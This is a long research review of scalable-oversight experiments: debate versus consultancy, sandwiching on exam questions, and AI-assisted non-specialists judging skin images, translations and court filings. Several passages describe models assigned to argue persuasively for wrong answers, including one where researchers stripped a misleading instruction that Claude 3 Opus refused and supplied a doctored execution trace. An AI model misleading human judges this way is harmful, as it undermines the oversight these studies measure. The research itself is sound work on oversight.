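Quotations seldom settle a question about surgery. Suppose two debaters disagree about whether a patient with a hernia needs an operation today. One quotes a textbook that calls a strangulated hernia an emergency, and the other quotes the same textbook on hernias that can safely wait. Both quotations are genuine, but the judge lacks the training to tell which kind of hernia the patient has.

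Both teams acknowledge this limit. Khan and colleagues add that their method depends on verified quotations, because otherwise the debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story. They also point out that a strong model may know things it can't easily cite or prove.

### Non-programmers judging code

A group at New York University, including researchers from both of these studies, tried to test judges with a real gap in skill. They asked five people who couldn't program which of two outputs a piece of code would produce for a given input. The judges had already worked on the debates run by Khan and colleagues. They could use a search engine, but on average they visited fewer than one website per session. The group ran two pilots, each with ten debates and ten consultancies.

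The first pilot used fairly easy problems and GPT-4 Turbo, which couldn't argue competently for wrong outputs. The second used harder problems and Claude 3 Opus, which refused when it detected instructions to mislead someone. The researchers removed those instructions and gave the model arguing for the wrong output a doctored step-by-step record of the program running, to make its case more concrete. It still made obvious mistakes, as did the model arguing for the right output on the harder problems, and the researchers dropped the project in that form.

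The paper doesn't count this result as evidence against debate, because judges did well even with a single consultant. Debate is supposed to protect judges from a model that can mislead them, and these models couldn't. Twenty debates would also have been too few to show much.

Models' lack of persuasiveness is probably less of an obstacle now. Hackenburg and colleagues (June 2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than debate champions, and Atlantico's *IA vs humains* (2026) attributes models' advantage over experienced debaters partly to how quickly they can produce dense information. The pilots are therefore worth repeating, but debate between more persuasive models also relies more on the assumption that the truth is easier to defend. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that true claims had a smaller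 persuasive advantage when models argued for them than when people did, and suggests that the advantage may shrink further as models become more persuasive.

### Contested and unfamiliar claims

Two newer studies test debate on claims about the real world. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The participants judged whether claims were true, for example that homemade cloth masks block fewer viral particles than surgical masks. GPT-4o argued using relevant sources, and judges could ask it questions.

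Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy left it almost unchanged, going from 61.4% to 60.0%. Most of debate's advantage came from people with mainstream views, who ended at 71% after debates and 56% after consultancies. Among sceptics the figures were 69% and 64%, a difference that could be due to chance. This is good evidence that debate can help people who already hold strong opinions, but weaker evidence about people who lack knowledge, since by 2025 most adults had heard a lot about masks and vaccines.

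*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing judges in a field they don't know. The researchers wrote questions about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life, and chose participants so that about half started with a false belief about the topic. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides and had no hidden text to quote. Each participant judged one question, before and after reading the exchange.

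Accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy and rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate, a statistically significant improvement within the debate group. But the 92 judges in that group gave only 53 right answers, seven more than expected by guessing, and the 80 in the consultancy group gave 39. With groups this small, the difference between the final scores could easily be chance. The debate group also started well below 50%, which left more room to improve.

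Judges' confidence was less informative here than in the story experiments. When judges in the study by Khan and colleagues were at least 75% confident after a debate, they were right 94% of the time. The corresponding figure in the study by Carro and colleagues was 74%, though that study used a slightly different scale and included judges who had also discussed the debate with others. Pooling judges' answers helped more. The accuracy of a vote weighted by confidence rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it.

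### The consultant who is wrong half the time

All these comparisons make debate look better by using a consultant who has to defend the wrong answer about half the time. A judge who believed everything this consultant said would score 50%, and no developer would deploy an assistant that bad. The consultancy judge also hears only one side. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) tested how much hearing only one side matters, using a model as the judge. On the harder questions, accuracy was 56.7% with one consultant, 62.0% with two consultants who argued for opposite answers without responding to each other, and 65.7% with debate. On the easier ones, it was 73.5%, 82.2% and 82.5%. More than half of debate's advantage on the harder questions, and nearly all of it on the easier ones, came from hearing a case for each answer.

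Michael and colleagues defend using a consultant who argues for the wrong answer half the time as a deliberate worst case of what training on raters' approval can produce. This design also puts consultancy and debate on an equal footing, because neither gives the judge a reason to favour one answer at the start.

Rahman and colleagues report consultancy results separately by which side the consultant argued and what the judge believed beforehand.

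| Consultant argued for | Right afterwards, among judges who started right | Right afterwards, among judges who started wrong | All judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 90% | 75% | 84% |
| The wrong answer | 49% | 19% | 37% |

(The last column is worked out from the other two and the number of sessions.)

About half of the judges who started with the right answer gave it up after hearing a case for the wrong one. That is over-reliance in the strict sense, and it supports the worst-case argument. But the same figures also support the objection. If the consultant is right with probability p, then

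accuracy with a consultant = p × 84% + (1 − p) × 37%

This exceeds debate's 70.1% once p is above about 70%. For the human consultants in the study by Michael and colleagues, the threshold is roughly 86%, assuming they argued for each answer equally often. These estimates are rough because judges would presumably trust a consultant more if they knew it was usually right. Recchia and colleagues similarly point out that the half-wrong baseline can't measure how much people defer to a model because they know it is usually right.

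Current models clear those thresholds on many questions. Carro and colleagues tested five commercial models on their questions, and the models answered between 85% and 93% correctly before seeing any debate. Someone who accepted the answers of any of these models would have done far better than the people who read debates, who got 57.6% right. When two copies of a model debate, the judge can't defer to the model in this way, because each copy defends the side it was given. This protects the judge from adopting the model's mistakes, but it also hides the model's own answer, which is the most useful thing a non-expert could learn.

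The case for debate therefore depends on how accurate judges are when the model's own answer is wrong. The table above doesn't show this, because consultants who argued for wrong answers had been told to. When the model's own answer is wrong, the copy assigned to argue for the right answer may be unable to produce the winning argument. Judges might then be less accurate than debate's average suggests, and experimenters would need to analyze those questions separately to find out.

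None of these experiments with human judges compares a full debate with open consultancy in a field the judges don't know. The closest is the preliminary experiment by Recchia and colleagues, in which adding one-turn debates to chatbot conversations brought no clear benefit. They also cite a 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues, who used models as judges and also found open consultancy hard to beat reliably. Both teams used a weaker form of open consultancy than the one Fabien Roger originally proposed in 2024, which would be even harder to beat.

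## Can assisted non-experts match experts on exam questions?

In 2022, Bowman and colleagues tested a simple form of open consultancy, in which people chatted with a model, on two sets of multiple-choice questions with published estimates of how well experts would do. With the model's help, participants scored much higher than the model alone and than they had without help, but they fell short of the expert estimates. A later reanalysis suggests that part of the gain did not come from catching the model's mistakes.

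### Chatting with an unreliable assistant

The first test was MMLU, which has four-option questions in 57 subjects, mostly from practice papers for school, university and professional exams. In one question, a widower sells farmland on condition that later owners build only single-family homes on lots of at least two acres, and the test-taker has to pick the legal name for that condition. The second test was QuALITY, the reading test, with five minutes per question. The assistant was an Anthropic chatbot that often made mistakes on both tests.

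Surge AI, a data-labelling company, supplied five participants for each test. They answered 100 questions with the assistant and then another 100 without it, stating their confidence in each answer. They saw the correct answer after every question. A developer without experts couldn't provide this feedback, but it seems to have taught the participants little, since their assisted accuracy rose by less than one percentage point from the first half of the questions to the second.

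| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Combined vote of four people with model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

In the best prompting setup, the researchers had the model reason through each question 20 times and kept the reasoning that a reward model scored highest. On MMLU, they also gave the model five solved examples.

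No experts took part in the experiment. The 90% for MMLU is the test creators' estimate of how a committee of experts would score, and Bowman and colleagues knew of no earlier scores from human participants. The 93.5% for QuALITY was scored by a team of people with no time limit, but their only expertise was having had time to read the story.

Both estimates are for groups, so the fairest comparison is with the combined vote, which fell 12 points short on MMLU and 7.5 on QuALITY. For individuals, assistance closed a little over half of the gap on MMLU and a little under two-thirds on QuALITY. The MMLU comparison depends on a guess about how well experts would score. If they had scored 80% on these questions, four assisted non-experts voting together would nearly have matched them.

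The table leaves out one of the five participants in each test. The two scored 84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY without help, well above what the others averaged with help. Bowman and colleagues excluded them because sandwiching needs participants who lack something the model can supply. They seemed unusually good at trivia and speed-reading, although the researchers couldn't rule out cheating. The exclusion makes sense for the design, but on these tests a developer might gain more from finding a better rater than from giving an average one a chatbot.

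### Cross-examining the assistant

Participants could question the assistant however they liked and reset the conversation to clear its memory. Resetting helped because the assistant tended not to contradict itself after making a mistake. On the farmland question, one participant first asked what kind of condition it was, without mentioning the options. After a reset, the participant asked the assistant to define the options and say which one fitted. After another reset, the participant asked the original question with all four options. The assistant's answers agreed on "negative covenant", which was correct.

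Participants wrote in their notes that they trusted the assistant's facts but not its arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. Some asked for definitions and facts before an answer, so that a wrong answer wouldn't influence them. Others turned each option into a separate true-or-false question, resetting between questions, and looked for inconsistencies. In the reading test, the most useful request was for a quotation, which participants could search for in the story.

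Checking for inconsistency doesn't catch mistakes that the model makes consistently. One MMLU question asked which style of leadership produced the most work in a 1939 experiment. A participant used the true-or-false method and asked about laissez-faire and authoritarian leadership in separate conversations. The assistant called both statements false, and credited democratic leadership in one conversation and "participative" leadership in the other. These answers were consistent, so the method didn't reveal the mistake. The participant chose "democratic", but the reference answer was "authoritarian".

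Assistance also made people more confident. On MMLU it made them overconfident, with average confidence rising from 54% to 80% while accuracy rose from 57% to 75%. In the reading test, unassisted participants had underestimated themselves, and their confidence became more realistic with help. The combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 MMLU questions but was right on only 81% of them, so about 16 of the group's 22 mistakes came with maximum confidence. A developer who sent an expert only the answers below 99% confidence would have caught about six of the 22.

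### Answer what you know, otherwise defer

Recchia and colleagues later analysed the transcripts from this experiment and from a replication with a stronger model. On MMLU, participants in the original experiment sent an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on questions they got wrong. In the replication, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. In the original experiment, accuracy was highest when participants didn't message the assistant at all. If cross-examination were the main reason for the gain, one might expect participants to do better on questions where they sent more messages.

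The researchers suggest that some of the gain could come from a simple rule, in which participants answer the questions they know and accept the model's answers to the rest. Suppose there are 100 four-option questions. A participant working alone knows 40 answers and guesses the other 60, getting 15 of those right, for a total of 55. The model gets 60 right, including 24 of the 40 that the participant knows and 36 of the other 60. By following the rule, the participant would get 76 right, the 40 they know plus the model's 36.

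| | 40 questions the person knows | 60 questions the person doesn't know | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 40 | 15 | 55 |
| Model alone | 24 | 36 | 60 |
| Person following the rule | 40 | 36 | 76 |

The person following the rule beats the model by 16 questions without detecting any of its errors. They know the answers to those 16 questions and don't need to look at the model's. On the 60 questions they don't know, they accept all 24 of the model's mistakes. The rule also lowers their accuracy on the 40 questions the model gets wrong. Alone, they would get 22 of these right (16 from knowledge and about six from lucky guesses), but with the rule they get only 16.

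In general,

accuracy with the rule = model's accuracy + share of questions the person knows and the model gets wrong

The second term shrinks as models improve. Suppose a new model gets 90 questions right, including all 40 that the person knows. The rule then gives 40 + 50 = 90, the same score as the model alone, because the person accepts all ten of the model's mistakes.

The rule closely fits the MMLU scores. By the know-or-guess calculation used for GPQA, unassisted participants knew about 43% of the answers. If the model was right on 57.2% of the rest, the rule predicts an assisted score of 75.6%, and the actual score was 75.4%. But this match is weak evidence that participants followed the rule, because the prediction rises to 80% if we use the model's accuracy with its best prompt, and it would fall if the model tended to fail on the same questions as people. The calculation also predicts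 between 72% and 77% for QuALITY, where participants scored 76.8% even though the rule would have been hard to follow.

On QuALITY, the number of messages was about 4.5 whether participants were right or wrong, and the replication found no significant relationship between message count and accuracy either. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to the time limit. Participants couldn't know the answers in advance and didn't have time to read the story, so more of the gain probably came from checking the assistant's quotations against the text. The reading test is therefore better evidence that people can check a model's claims, at least when all they lack is time.

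Another possible explanation for the pattern on MMLU is that hard questions lead to long conversations. *Knowledge-Certainty Diversity Predicts Human-Human and Human-AI Open-Ended Discussion Synergy* (2025) offers some support for this. In one of its experiments, people were initially right 90% of the time on questions where the model never gave an answer and 54% of the time on questions they discussed with it, as one would expect if people turn to a model when they are unsure. But the model was also right less often on the discussed questions (75%) than on those where people saw its answer and didn't discuss it (90%). Participants in the 2022 experiment may likewise have caught some errors in long conversations and still ended up wrong more often, because those questions were harder for everyone.

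### Taking away what people already know

Recchia and colleagues then ran a preliminary experiment in which the rule would be of little use. Each of the 192 participants, recruited online, was given four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban. Unassisted participants got 55% right, which suggests that they knew only about 10% of the answers. The researchers chose the questions so that the model, when asked directly, was right on exactly three of each person's four. Someone who followed the rule perfectly would have got about 77.5% right, barely better than the model's 75%.

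Participants chatted with GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked and spent a median of about seven minutes per question. Half of them read the model's arguments for both answers before chatting. The instructions included the strategies that participants in the 2022 experiment had recommended.

People who only chatted with the model scored 69%, significantly worse than if they had accepted its direct answers. People who also saw both arguments scored 73%, which wasn't significantly different from the model's score. The arguments didn't significantly improve overall accuracy over chatting alone.

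Each participant faced one question that the model had got wrong, so there were 192 chances to correct it. They gave the right answer in 72 of these cases, or 38%. People who had seen both arguments did significantly better here, although the researchers hadn't planned this comparison in advance. To see how the corrections came about, Recchia and colleagues read all 72 conversations:

- In 20 cases, the chatbot supported the right answer during the conversation, despite having got the question wrong earlier.
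- In 12 cases, the success had little to do with questioning the model. For example, four people seem to have entered the opposite of what they meant, and six learned nothing useful.
- In the other 40 cases, the participant drew out a contradiction, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both.

So cross-examination corrected 72 of the model's errors, about one in five. That is a success for people with almost no knowledge of the subjects, but their overall accuracy of 71% implies that they also got about 100 questions wrong that the model had got right, which is more than they corrected. The successes may also be hard to repeat with better models, which should contradict themselves less often.

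Some questioning strategies may help by making the model reason more, even if the person never judges its answers. Recchia and colleagues had GPT-3.5 imitate each participant's way of questioning the model on 72 new questions. The best participant's conversations raised the model's accuracy from 75% to about 85%. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to long exchanges that led the model to reconsider, much as asking it to reason step by step does. Many newer models reason at length before they answer, so prompting them to do so should help less.

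### A stronger and a weaker model

If people contribute mainly by knowing things the model doesn't, they should add more to a weak model than to a strong one. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) helps test this by comparing people alone, models alone and people chatting with models on 396 MMLU questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. The main study had 650 online workers and two models, GPT-4o and the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b.

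| Compared with the model alone | Person with GPT-4o | Person with Llama-3.1-8b |
|---|---|---|
| More accurate | 15% of questions | 44% of questions |
| Less accurate | 57% of questions | 39% of questions |

The rule predicts this pattern, although people also noticed mistakes more often in the weaker model's reasoning. People still did better with assistance than alone. Those who answered first and then consulted a model corrected 54% of their wrong answers and changed 10% of their right answers to wrong ones.

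People did worse than GPT-4o partly because they often didn't give it the full question. Chang and colleagues looked at more than 300 conversations in which the person ended up with a wrong answer, although GPT-4o was right every time when given the full question. GPT-4o had told the person the right answer in only 36% of these conversations. In the rest, its answer was wrong or unclear, often because the person had asked a related question or left out a necessary detail. Raters could avoid much of this if the software automatically gave the model the full question, which the 2022 set-up for MMLU didn't do either.

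### What a convincing test would need

*ChatBench* had no expert group, and GPT-4o dates from 2024. A newer paper, *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), describes a sandwiching design in which experts evaluate how closely a model's output matches what a non-expert wanted. This restores the expert evaluation that Bowman and colleagues replaced with an answer key. But the non-expert's task is to guide the model towards a result they can't fully specify, not to tell right exam answers from wrong ones.

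To find out whether assisted non-experts match experts, researchers would have to test real experts on the same questions with the same time limit. Comparing against a hypothetical committee isn't enough, particularly when the remaining gap is only about ten points. Participants shouldn't see the correct answers during the test, and the score for the model alone should come from the best available prompting.

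Researchers should also report each group's accuracy on the questions the model gets wrong, to distinguish people who catch mistakes from people who follow the rule. Xu and colleagues likewise see helping people catch AI mistakes and sending them the right decisions as among the main bottlenecks.

Measuring how accurate assisted raters are on the questions a model gets wrong is expensive when the model is rarely wrong. Estimating that accuracy to within about ten percentage points takes roughly 100 model errors, and a model that is right 96% of the time makes that many in 2,500 questions. Researchers can save money by including a larger share of questions the model gets wrong, as long as they recalculate overall accuracy for the model's normal error rate. But raters who see an assistant fail on, say, a quarter of the questions may trust it less than they would in ordinary work, and so catch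 more of its mistakes.

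## Can assisted non-specialists match specialists in medicine, translation and law?

Medical researchers can compare non-specialists who have AI help with working specialists who don't, using the same cases. The exam-question studies lacked this comparison. The best examples come from skin disease, which family doctors see often but know much less about than dermatologists do. An AI trained on photographs can suggest a diagnosis. Studies of translation and law seldom test specialists directly, but their tasks are closer to rating because the person decides whether to accept a finished piece of work.

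### Family doctors and dermatologists

*Development and Assessment of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Tool for Skin Condition Diagnosis* (Jain, Way and colleagues, 2021) studied this kind of help for primary-care doctors and nurse practitioners. *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones* (Groh, Badri and colleagues, 2024) gave generalists and dermatologists the same test. Its main results come from 350 primary-care doctors and 296 dermatologists. Each doctor saw one photograph at a time, with no patient history, and typed up to three possible diagnoses, with the most likely first. The doctor then saw an AI's suggestion and could make it the first choice, add it to the list or ignore it.

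Some doctors got suggestions from a real classifier that was right 47% of the time. For the others, the researchers changed about two-thirds of its wrong answers to right ones, which raised its accuracy to 84%, to imitate a future system. These are the results with the real classifier on the eight diseases that made up most of the test:

| | First diagnosis right | Right diagnosis anywhere on the list |
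|---|---|---|
| Primary-care doctors alone | 13% | 17% |
| Primary-care doctors with AI | 22% | 47% |
| Dermatologists alone | 27% | 37% |
| Dermatologists with AI | 36% | 60% |

Judged by their first diagnosis, generalists trailed unassisted dermatologists by 14 points without AI and by five points with it. With the improved AI, they finished four points ahead. The generalists had the same training in both cases, so whether they "matched specialists" depended on how good the AI was.

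The result also depended on the measure. When a correct diagnosis anywhere on the list counted, generalists beat dermatologists by ten points even with the weaker AI. The AI's suggestion gave them a fourth guess, but they still scored 46% when it replaced their third. Generalists could add the suggestion to their list without judging it better than their own ideas, but they had to make that judgment to put it first. A rater choosing between two answers also has to decide which is better, so the first column is the better guide to rating.

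The generalists made poor use of the AI. Its suggestions were right 84% of the time, but the doctors' first diagnosis was right only about 31% of the time. The classifier had an easier task, since it chose among nine categories and the doctors among hundreds, but many doctors must have ranked a correct suggestion second or ignored it. Assisted generalists' first diagnoses were also seven percentage points less accurate when the button for making the suggestion their first choice was listed last instead of first, a larger difference than the five points between them and dermatologists.

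Wrong suggestions seemed to do little harm, lowering first-diagnosis accuracy by 1.2 points in both groups, which could be chance. But if generalists were right on only about 13% of these photographs too, that drop would be roughly a tenth of their right answers. The doctors also got the reference diagnosis after each photograph, so they could learn how far to trust the AI, and raters don't normally get that feedback.

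One result suggests that using an AI's suggestions well takes some of the expertise they are meant to replace. The classifier was about equally accurate on light and dark skin, but its help widened the gap between generalists' accuracy on light skin and on dark skin by five percentage points. It had no such clear effect on dermatologists. Groh and colleagues suggest that generalists know less about which diseases they can rule out on dark skin, which makes it harder for them to tell which suggestions to reject.

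The dermatologists' 27% is also a low bar. In a clinic, they could ask about symptoms, change the light and look at the rest of the skin. Primary-care doctors exceeded 27% without AI when their opinions were pooled. Their most common first diagnosis was right for 33% of the photographs, compared with 48% for the most common one among dermatologists.

### Beginners and experts with a dermatoscope

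*Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (2020) provides the clearest case of non-specialists catching up. Tschandl, Rinner and Kittler asked 302 people, over half of them dermatologists, to choose among seven diagnoses for pigmented skin spots photographed through a dermatoscope, a lighted magnifier. Seeing the AI's probability for each diagnosis raised their accuracy from 63.6% to 77.0%, and the least experienced participants gained the most.

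In another test, on images that patients had taken themselves, people with less than a year's experience rose to the level of experts with the AI's help. But the groups reflect experience with the instrument, so a "beginner" could be a qualified dermatologist. Only 14 people had more than ten years' experience, too few to rule out a real difference. The images also included few cancers and no melanomas, which are among the most important spots to recognize.

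The form of help also mattered in the skin study, but the results differed from those of the fact-checking experiments, where raters did best with quoted evidence and no verdict. The closest thing to evidence in the skin study was a set of similar images with known diagnoses, and it didn't improve accuracy. Participants spent about 16 seconds on each case with the images, compared with under five with the probabilities, and looked at fewer images as they went on. The images probably didn't help because comparing two dark spots takes skill that beginners lack, whereas anyone can read a quotation.

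A beginner can use a verdict without that skill, but has no way to check it. Tschandl and colleagues altered some of the AI's correct outputs to favour a random wrong diagnosis. Participants typically gained 9.5% from the normal outputs and lost 6.3% with the altered ones, and this happened at every level of experience. Beginners tended to accept advice that contradicted them even when they felt confident. Unaltered outputs could also mislead people, because an AI may do much worse on unfamiliar images. This one got 76% of the standard test images right but only 54% of the patients' own images, which included kinds of spot missing from its training.

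The same team also turned something the AI had learned into a lesson. When the AI identified a sun-related growth called pigmented actinic keratosis, it relied more than usual on the skin around the spot, where sun damage shows. The researchers taught 189 medical students to look there, and the share of these growths they recognized rose from 32.5% to 47.3%. Such a lesson avoids the risk of wrong AI suggestions about individual cases, but it works only for knowledge that fits into a simple instruction.

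### Members of the public with the right answers on screen

*Research into how AI can help users understand skin conditions* (Sayres and Liu, 2026) describes a Google experiment with 2,345 members of the public, who, unlike doctors, may not recognize the names of skin diseases. Participants read other people's cases and imagined having the condition themselves. One group used their usual tools, such as web search. Another saw three to seven conditions suggested by an AI, with textbook pictures and descriptions. A third saw the same display with conditions chosen by a panel of dermatologists, whose list also served as the reference answer. The percentages come from ReachMD's news report on the experiment, *AI Dermatology Tools Improve Patient Diagnostic Accuracy in Survey Study* (2026), except for the third row, which is calculated from the first two.

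| | Usual tools | AI's list | Dermatologists' list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named a condition | 41% | 62% | 62% |
| Named a right one | 8% | 23% | 36% |
| Right, when they named one | 19% | 37% | 59% |

The third group shows how much knowledge can get lost between an assistant and its user. Their list was right by definition, but in 38% of cases people didn't name a condition, and in another 26% they named one that didn't match. The software displayed the list without any questions, so the loss came afterwards, when people had to compare the pictures and descriptions with the case and commit to a name. In *ChatBench*, by contrast, people often didn't get the model's knowledge because they left details out of their questions.

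Knowing the name of a condition didn't help people much in deciding what to do. People with their usual tools chose an appropriate next step, such as a home remedy or an urgent clinic visit, 60% of the time. The dermatologists' list raised this to about 63%, and the AI's list made no significant difference. People with the AI's list were slightly more likely to choose a less urgent step than a dermatologist would (30% of the time, compared with 27%). Sayres and Liu think the problem may be that the descriptions covered each condition in general and not the severity of the particular case, which a non-expert still has to judge.

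A smaller study of 110 people with skin concerns found a similar loss. Clinicians considered 86% of the app's predictions consistent with their own assessments. The app made participants several times more likely to name their condition correctly, but most still couldn't name it.

### Judging a translation into a language you can't read

In *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) tested two ways to help 65 doctors who knew no Chinese judge Chinese translations. The doctors read 28 sentences from the instructions that emergency patients take home, along with Google's Chinese translations. They decided whether to give each translation to a patient who reads only Chinese.

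Three bilingual doctors had already rated the 28 translations. They considered 13 inadequate and nine at least moderately dangerous. Their ratings served only as the reference answers, so the study can't show how close the assisted doctors came to a bilingual doctor working alone.

All the doctors first judged the sentences without help. Then 30 judged them again with a label showing a program's estimate of the translation's quality, and 35 did so with a back-translation, the Chinese translated back into English by Google Translate. The labels led to better decisions overall, on a measure that gives more credit for confident, correct decisions. Back-translation was better at exposing the most dangerous errors.

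The labels did a poor job of flagging the nine dangerous translations. Two were labeled "consistent" with the original, and five were labeled as keeping most of its meaning. Only two got the lowest label, which means that significant parts are missing. The program that assigns the labels was trained to score overall translation quality, so one wrong number in a long sentence may hardly lower the score, even if the number is a dose. The label also doesn't show where the problem is, so doctors can't use their medical knowledge to judge how much it matters.

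Back-translation does let them use it. Suppose the Chinese version of "Stop the tablets if you feel faint" leaves out the word for "stop". The back-translation will probably tell the patient to take the tablets when faint, and any doctor will see the danger. But back-translation can also hide an error. Doctors sometimes call a short course of one drug a "bridge" to another. If the software picks the Chinese word for a bridge over a river, that word will probably come back as "bridge" and look correct. The one translation in the study that the bilingual doctors rated life-threatening included "one week of Clonazepam-am-bridge" (clonazepam is a drug for seizures). Back-translation can also add errors of its own and make a good translation look bad.

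Back-translation can give false reassurance. Mehandru and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Zouhar and colleagues, in which people booked hotel rooms in a language they didn't speak. Back-translation made them much more confident, but the translations were no better.

The doctors always judged without help first, so some of their improvement may have come from seeing the sentences a second time, though this doesn't affect the comparison between the two aids. The researchers also chose sentences that were likely to be mistranslated. An earlier study of similar instructions found a risk of significant harm in 8% of the sentences in Google's Chinese translations. When dangerous errors are that rare, raising many false alarms would be a bigger drawback than it was here. The participants also knew medicine, even though they weren't specialists in the language. A rater who knew neither Chinese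 nor medicine could spot a missing "stop" but might not recognize a dangerous change of drug.

### Law students reviewing debt cases

If someone sued over a debt doesn't respond, the court can issue a default judgment, which is a ruling against them without a trial. Court staff must first check that the company suing has filed the right evidence. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Los Angeles court where staff attorneys spend about four minutes on each case and have over a dozen requirements to check.

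The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes, then gave them real case files, a checklist and up to ten minutes per case. Some students, chosen at random, also had an assistant built on GPT-4.1. For each requirement, it recommended "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and gave a short explanation with quotations or tables from the file, which students could open in the original document.

| Requirement | Students alone | Students with assistant | Assistant alone | Defects caught, alone and with assistant |
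|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, and whether the claim is in time | 78% | 88% | 87% | 29 and 31 of 32 |
| Amount of the debt | 86% | 95% | 94% | 11 and 12 of 14 |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 92% | 89% | 13 and 12 of 19 |
| Who has owned the debt | 88% | 93% | 92% | 3 and 3 of 6 |
| Sum requested matches the complaint | 90% | 91% | 93% | 11 and 17 of 18 |
| Proof that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 98% | 96% | no defects |
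| Sworn declaration | 97% | 99% | 98% | no defects |

(The numbers of defects caught are worked out from the published rates.)

On average, the assistant made students 5.3 percentage points more accurate and about a quarter faster. But most requirements were satisfied, so someone who approved everything without reading it would have been right about 94% of the time, the same as the assisted students. The assistant helped mainly by stopping students from rejecting sound items. Across all seven requirements, it reduced these wrong rejections from about 144 to 76, and missed defects from about 22 to 14.

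The largest significant gains came on dates, amounts and addresses, which students had to find in files averaging 55 pages. Once the assistant has quoted the line that gives a payment date, anyone can check it. Tracing who has owned a debt takes more reasoning, and students caught three of the six defects of this kind with or without help. Six defects are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result fits the other evidence on which claims non-experts can check.

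Worledge and colleagues report that students caught most of the assistant's mistakes but followed some wrong recommendations on requirements that unassisted students got right. The accuracies in the table imply that the assistant made about 104 mistakes and the students who used it made about 90. If those students caught more than half of the assistant's mistakes, they must also have overruled roughly 40 correct recommendations. They were still slightly more accurate than the assistant, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The freelancers who researched GPT-4's answers online gained no accuracy by overruling it.

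No court attorneys took part in the experiment, so the only specialists to compare the students with are those who handled the original cases. Of 92 requests for default judgment, six had defects that should have prevented a judgment, but the court hadn't rejected any on these grounds. In the experiment, students without the assistant rejected eight of 11 cases with such defects, and students with it rejected nine. The students seem to have outdone the court even without the assistant. But they had more than twice as much time per case as the court and a checklist that it doesn't normally use, so I wouldn't take this as evidence that law students know more than court attorneys.

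Specialists also did a lot of the work in advance. Judges and attorneys from the court helped define the requirements, and a court attorney helped design the training. Ajeya Cotra's sandwiching design would rule out that kind of expert input, but a developer might be willing to pay experts once for a checklist that non-experts can apply thousands of times.

The reference answers came from the majority vote of three trained law students, not from senior lawyers. For the date of last payment, the annotators' agreement was 88%, the same as the assisted students' accuracy. Some of the assisted students' apparent mistakes may therefore be mistakes in the reference answers.

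### Doing specialists' work

In other experiments, people use AI to produce work rather than rate it. Worledge and colleagues cite one by Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz in which GPT-4 made 59 law students much faster at drafting legal documents, with little or no change in quality. Such results are little evidence of how well people can rate with AI help. A student can hand in a competent contract that the model mostly wrote and get credit for the model's knowledge, but a rater comparing two contracts has to know why one is better. On the other hand, someone who couldn't draft a contract might still notice that one version leaves out the payment date.

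A study by Nielsen and colleagues, cited in the same paper, used a task closer to reviewing. As with the debt cases, students benefited from being shown where to look. When AI highlighted passages in legal complaints, 206 law students finished their task 30% faster with no measured loss of quality. AI summaries alone saved no time and didn't improve the work.

### How the answer depends on the task

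Non-specialists have the best chance of matching specialists when the hard part is finding something they could understand once they saw it, such as a date in a case file. The assistant can search for it, and the person can still catch the assistant's mistakes. The debt cases support this, although a proper test would give court attorneys the same files and time limit of ten minutes.

Beginners and generalists can match specialists' scores at naming a disease from a picture if the AI is good enough, but largely by accepting its suggestions. A developer who wants labels for such images should check the AI's accuracy on that type of image, because the non-specialist won't notice when it fails.

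Translation falls somewhere between these. Back-translation lets doctors judge an error they couldn't otherwise see, but only if the error still shows when the text is translated back into English.

The evidence is weakest for decisions about what to do in a particular case. People given the dermatologists' own list were barely better than people with a search engine at deciding how urgently someone needed care. Many of the answers developers most want checked involve such decisions, because people ask chatbots whether to see a doctor as well as what a rash is called.

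## Do assisted raters take over the assistant's mistakes?

In many experiments so far, non-specialists improved mainly by accepting an assistant's suggestions, which works only when the assistant is right. Shi and colleagues ran the largest test of what happens when it is wrong, and found that assisted raters corrected about 40% fewer of the model's errors than unassisted raters did.

### Similar accuracy, fewer corrections

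Shi and colleagues collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items, many of which resemble the work developers give to raters. For some items, people judged whether an AI's message was deceptive, or whether a household robot should carry out an instruction or refuse it as unsafe. For others, they chose the better of two replies or answered questions that tested their knowledge of different cultures.

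Three people judged each item without help. Three more saw up to three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, each with a short reason. Another three worked through subtasks that Gemini 3 Flash had written and partly answered. Each group's answer was the most common one among its three members. Each model also answered every item alone, so the researchers could separate the items it got right from those it got wrong.

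| | Model right | Model wrong | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help (items sorted by Sonnet's answers) | 76% | 36.7% | 62.5% |
| Candidate answers from Sonnet | 84% | 20.6% | 61.7% |
| No help (items sorted by Gemini's answers) | 78% | 36.2% | 62.5% |
| Subtasks from Gemini | 89% | 21.8% | 64.5% |

(The "model right" column is worked back from the other figures.)

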